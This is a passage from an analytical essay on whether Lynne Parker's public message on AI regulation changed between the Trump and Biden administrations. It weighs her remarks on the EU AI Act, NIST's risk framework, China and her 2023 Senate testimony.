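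The gap she described has not closed. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2025. That share is a poor measure of NAIRR, because NAIRR was meant to give many more people the means to do research, and universities can do useful work without building the largest models.

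## Did her message change between Trump and Biden?

Trump and Biden both promised more money for AI research, so Parker could say much the same about it under either president. Her remarks on regulation are a better test of whether her message changed. In January 2020, under Trump, she said the government wanted to avoid "top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations", a remark that Inquirer Technology and other outlets reported. In November 2021, under Biden, she called the European Union's proposed AI law "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider". Most of what she said about AI stayed the same between those dates. Her attitude to European regulation seems to have changed, but the evidence comes mainly from a single answer she gave at a conference.

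### What the two administrations had in common

When Parker left the White House in August 2022, she told FedScoop that the Trump and Biden administrations were more alike than different on AI. Few people were better placed to compare them, although she was also defending four years of her own work.

Much of that work did carry over. In December 2020 Trump ordered agencies to list their own uses of AI, and twenty departments and agencies had done so by May 2023, according to *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* (Parker, 2023), her written statement to a Senate committee. The law that created Parker's office, which Congress passed at the end of Trump's term, also required NIST to write an AI risk management framework. NIST published it under Biden, in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and gives companies a method for finding, measuring and managing what could go wrong with an AI system. This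 is close to what Parker wanted in 2019, when she said nobody knew the standard for trustworthiness.

She also kept using the same terms. She spoke of a risk-based approach in April 2019 and was still recommending one in October 2022, in a public conversation with Kratsios, who had become a managing director of Scale AI. Scale AI's summary of the event, *The Future of AI in America* (2022), names her model for this approach as the "NIST National AI Initiative Act". There is no law by that name; the summary's writer seems to have combined the National AI Initiative Act with the NIST framework, and Parker probably meant the framework.

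At Fortune's conference in November 2021, she relied on Trump-era documents to defend the government's conduct. When the discussion turned to AI in cyberattacks, she said the United States should always follow its own principles, and mentioned those of the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the civilian agencies, which all date from 2020.

Parker also thought the parties largely agreed. Reilly paraphrased her as saying that most AI legislation passes with support from both parties and both chambers. She said that people at one end of a spectrum worry about irresponsible uses of AI, people at the other end worry about losing its benefits if innovation stalls, and "people on all sides of the political spectrum" see the need for balance. She didn't link either end to a party.

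The National AI Initiative Act is a good example of what she meant. Congress passed it inside a defence bill, over a veto that Trump had cast for reasons unrelated to AI, and Trump's White House opened the office it required eleven days later. But few members of Congress decide how to vote on a defence bill based on its AI provisions, and these provisions placed no duties on companies. Republicans and Democrats could agree on them and still disagree about regulating AI, so the bipartisan record provides little evidence about the part of Parker's message that was most likely to change.

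### Europe in the AP profile

The idea that her message changed comes from the AP profile of June 2021, carried by The Republic. AP's reporter contrasted the Trump administration's warnings against what Parker "then called 'top-down' regulation" with her statement that she was now looking closely at Europe's efforts to limit risky applications. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act two months earlier.

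This evidence is weaker than it looks, because AP quoted only "top-down" directly and the sentence about Europe is a paraphrase. Any official whose job included international work would have been studying the world's first general law on AI, whichever president she served. In her quoted comment on these efforts, Parker said they were about "like-minded countries coming together" to show how to use AI appropriately, and she did not mention copying European rules.

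AP also wrote that one of her first tasks was to adapt to Biden's priorities, which included the social risks of AI, health equity and climate change. Parker talked about making sure that "we're not achieving biased outcomes", but she had been talking about biased decisions and unrepresentative data since 2019. The short version of the story that WNKY ran attributes the greater emphasis on social risks to the administration in its text, but to "Biden's AI czar" in its headline.

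### What she said to Fortune

The Fortune interview is better evidence, because Reilly quoted her answer at length. She was asked whether the United States should have a vision for regulating AI similar to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Her reply also shows how a remark can grow. Fortune published three versions of it, and *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's AI Priorities*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gave a fourth.

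| Version | Wording | What it commits her to |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune's headline | The US "should model Europe's approach to regulation" | Following Europe |
| Reilly's paraphrase | "it's a must" | A vision for AI regulation similar to GDPR |
| Parker's quoted words | "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider" | Praise for the EU AI Act, and a suggestion to look at it |
| ASME's summary | "how the U.S. can follow the EU's approach" | Explaining how to follow Europe |

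"Consider" is a cautious word because a government can consider a law and decide against it. Parker may also have said something like "it's a must" on stage, but Reilly didn't put the phrase in quotation marks. ASME also changed Reilly's account by attributing the warning against piecemeal rules to the EU instead of Parker.

Much of her answer would not have stood out under Trump. She said that "just a patchwork of regulatory approaches" doesn't help innovation, the same argument she had made for the regulatory principles in January 2020. She also said that the right regulation can spur innovation because people won't use technology they don't trust. OMB had made a similar point in its final memo of November 2020.

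One of two new things in her message was her praise for a comprehensive law. That praise may be weaker than it sounds, because she may have used "comprehensive" for anything that covers all kinds of AI, binding or not. In 2023 she also used it for NIST's voluntary framework. But the EU AI Act was plainly a proposal for binding law, and she brought it up herself when asked about GDPR and said the United States should consider it.

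The other new element, Parker's call for countries to work together on regulation, is the clearer change, though it has attracted less attention. In January 2020 she thought it unrealistic to expect one regulatory approach to work everywhere, and wanted each country to apply shared principles in its own way. By November 2021 she said that "we around the world need to do this together" and that democracies should look "consistently" at how to regulate.

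Circumstances had changed as well as the president. In early 2020 Kratsios was inviting Europe to use the American principles as a framework. After the 2020 election Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed that the US and EU work together on global standards for regulating AI, "aligned with EU values", according to CSIS's *What's Ahead for a Cooperative Regulatory Agenda on Artificial Intelligence?*. Parker could have become more interested in common rules because they had become more likely.

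Her praise also applied to a draft less than seven months old. European lawmakers later added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which developers use to build chatbots. Nagrath (2026), a critic of the law, objects to these duties and other burdens on American firms in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. The Fortune interview doesn't show what Parker thinks of them. The Act has since become law, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU was enforcing parts of it in October 2026 amid criticism within the EU about the pace and resourcing.

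### Can both approaches be risk-based?

Parker had always favoured a risk-based approach, and both the EU AI Act and the American preference for sector-by-sector rules loosely fit that description. As Nagrath describes it, the Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour), places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, and places few on low-risk ones. Kratsios, while at Scale AI, told a House hearing that he wanted a "sector-specific, risk-based approach", according to ExecutiveGov's *Scale AI's Michael Kratsios*. He and the Act's drafters are very far apart on regulation, so the label they share does little to reconcile Parker's two remarks.

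The EU and American approaches differed in what followed from an assessment of risk. The EU's draft classed software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so its makers would have duties across the whole Union once the law applied. Under the American principles of 2020, those makers would have no new duties unless an agency with authority over hiring decided to write a rule. Regulators had to assess risk "prior to any regulatory action", in the words of a White House fact sheet quoted in Reuters' *White House proposes regulatory principles to govern AI use*.

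Parker's steady use of "risk-based" shows that she always wanted stricter oversight for more dangerous uses of AI, but not that she always wanted the same kind of law, because the phrase fits both kinds.

Her 2020 objection to "blanket," one-size-fits-all, top-down regulation applies only partly to the EU AI Act. The Act sets very different requirements for a spam filter and a hiring program, so it is not one-size-fits-all. Whether it is a "blanket" regulation is arguable, because it covers every sector but leaves most systems nearly alone. It is certainly top-down, because legislators in Brussels decide the categories for everyone. Someone who held the 2020 view could sincerely admire much of the Act, but would have to give up some of the objection to top-down rules.

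### Speaking for each president

A simpler explanation is that Parker was describing the policy of whichever president she worked for, as officials are supposed to do. That would account for both remarks even if she hadn't changed her mind.

Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, told AP in 2021 that the tone had changed between the presidents. He said the Biden administration's new AI.gov website presented "AI as a global project, improving humanity", whereas the Trump administration had talked about "a race that we have to win". AP called the differences subtle and noted that both administrations had promised more research money, new technical standards and guidance on regulation.

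Calo also guessed at Parker's sympathies. He said he couldn't imagine her with an "America First" bumper sticker and thought she was probably "a better fit with the Biden administration" because she believed in expertise. He didn't cite anything she had said or done. Experts disagree about regulation, so a belief in expertise isn't much evidence of her view on it.

Her later career doesn't fit Calo's guess well. After the 2024 election, Trump chose her as executive director of his council of science advisers, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. By February 2025 she was principal deputy director of OSTP, working under Kratsios, and Trump had already revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Parker returned to the language of a race, in her own name,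 describing the coming plan as "the first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance".

Press offices often draft quotations of this kind, so it isn't strong evidence of what she believed, though it is good evidence that she would put her name to each administration's vocabulary. In 2021 she had told the Fortune audience that "this administration has been very firmly behind" technologies that "affirm democracies", which presents the idea as Biden's policy. The press release that quotes her also says the plan will prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, but that wording is the White House's and not part of her quotation.

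This explanation doesn't fully account for her Fortune remark, which went further than Biden's policy. His White House never proposed a comprehensive law like the EU's. It seems more likely that she was adding a view of her own than that she misstated the official position. She also helped develop the policies she presented, including Trump's 2019 executive order, so the official position in those years was partly her work.

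Perhaps the best reading combines the two. Parker seems to have consistently preferred to match oversight to risk, and to have praised Europe's way of doing so more readily under a president who wanted to cooperate with Europe.

### China under both presidents

AP listed criticism of China among the things that had not changed, and public remarks from 2020 and 2021 clearly support that. On the January 2020 press call, Kratsios condemned authoritarian governments that use AI to "track, surveil, and imprison their own people", as VentureBeat reported. Parker made her own strongest comments in 2021, when she told AP that China and other authoritarian countries had used AI to violate human rights, and said at Fortune's conference, "Obviously, we don't want to use technology in order to repress people".

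She treated China as both a competitor and a bad example. At Fortune she said that China's massive amount of data was one of its big advantages, and that democracies could compete by using privacy-enhancing technologies together. These are techniques for learning from data without exposing the people it describes. For instance, hospitals in several countries could train a model together without sharing patient records.

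In January 2020 she had hoped that machines able to learn from a few examples would eliminate the same Chinese advantage. Her worry was the same under both presidents, but only the later solution depended on cooperation with allies. In 2021 she wanted democracies to cooperate partly so that they could compete with China, so Calo's contrast between a race and a global project doesn't describe her remarks well.

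### Out of office

Parker did not speak for a president between August 2022 and January 2025. She went back to the University of Tennessee, and had retired by the time she returned to OSTP. Her fullest statement from this period is her Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, in which she noted that the opinions were solely her own.

The hearing was about the government's use of AI. Parker told the senators that agencies used AI for everything from sorting paperwork to predicting the paths of hurricanes, and that these uses did not all need the same oversight. She wanted a risk-based approach to each one. An agency would start with a standard risk assessment, and any use that posed "more than insignificant risks" would need further controls. Among her ten recommendations, she asked Congress to:

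- require every federal agency to use NIST's risk framework
- require each agency to publish an AI strategy and keep it up to date
- have each agency appoint a chief AI officer, and bring these officers together in a council led jointly by OMB and her old office
- give agencies money for trying out AI
- authorise and fund the shared computing resource she had helped to design

This position was firmer than the one she had defended in 2020, but it concerned a different subject. She wanted Congress to make a voluntary framework compulsory for the government, but did not propose doing the same for companies. She hoped that good practice in government would "inspire similar responsible practices in the private sector". She cited both Trump's 2020 order on agencies' use of AI and the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

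Experience may explain why she now wanted legal requirements. Congress and Trump had both told OMB in 2020 to write guidance for agencies on using AI, but in May 2023 OMB was still only planning a draft. Parker told the committee that the lack of guidance was slowing responsible use. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked her about the National AI Initiative Office, where her old job had been vacant for nine months, Parker said filling it was imperative, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023).

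Parker did not call for a general AI law or mention the EU AI Act in her written testimony. That proves little on its own, given the subject of the hearing. But Hassan then asked about a national strategy to stop people using AI against the public, which gave Parker an opening to recommend a general law. She is quoted as replying, "We need an approach to be able to govern that responsible use of AI". Supporters of the EU AI Act and supporters of light regulation could both agree with that.

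A year later she had another opportunity, at a panel of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF. Her slides, *Considerations for Policymakers* (Parker, 2024), advised policymakers to state measurable goals and let researchers work out how to reach them. They also covered training and the concentration of AI jobs, noting that ten metropolitan areas had more than 60 percent of advertised jobs in generative AI. They did not mention general AI legislation. If the Fortune remark had reflected a strong belief in a European-style law, she would probably have written something in favor of one once she was free to.

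### Parker in 2021 and Kratsios in 2026

Parker left OSTP again in August 2025, shortly after the White House released the AI Action Plan. In a LinkedIn post quoted by MeriTalk, she wrote that she had returned "with one goal", to help the office get off to a fast start, and was now going back to retirement. She listed new initiatives in AI innovation and education among the office's achievements. Dean Ball, an adviser who played a large part in writing the plan, announced his departure the same week. Nothing in either announcement suggests a disagreement over policy.

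Kratsios stayed, and his opinion of European regulation has hardly changed in six years. When the EU set out its ideas on AI in February 2020, he called them clumsy (Boyd, 2020). In January 2026 he told NBC News that "overburdening regulations, like the EU AI Act", were "an absolute disaster". Parker had left five months earlier, and she is not on record as agreeing. Her 2021 praise was nearly the opposite, although it was for the draft law and he was criticising the finished one.

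Parker and Kratsios both objected to conflicting rules. Kratsios told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that making entrepreneurs comply with "50 different sets of AI rules is actually anti-innovation", according to Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane*. Parker had said much the same about a patchwork of rules in 2020 and 2021. Kratsios wanted a single national policy, and defended an executive order under which the Justice Department would sue states over some of their AI laws. Parker, after making her complaint in 2021, recommended that the United States consider the European approach.

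Parker also argued that day that regulation can help innovation by building trust. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, made the same argument in autumn 2026 while acknowledging that Washington opposed international rules, Uuk reported. Virkkunen also told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that Europe and the United States were closer than they sounded, because American states and courts were arriving at similar safeguards one case at a time.
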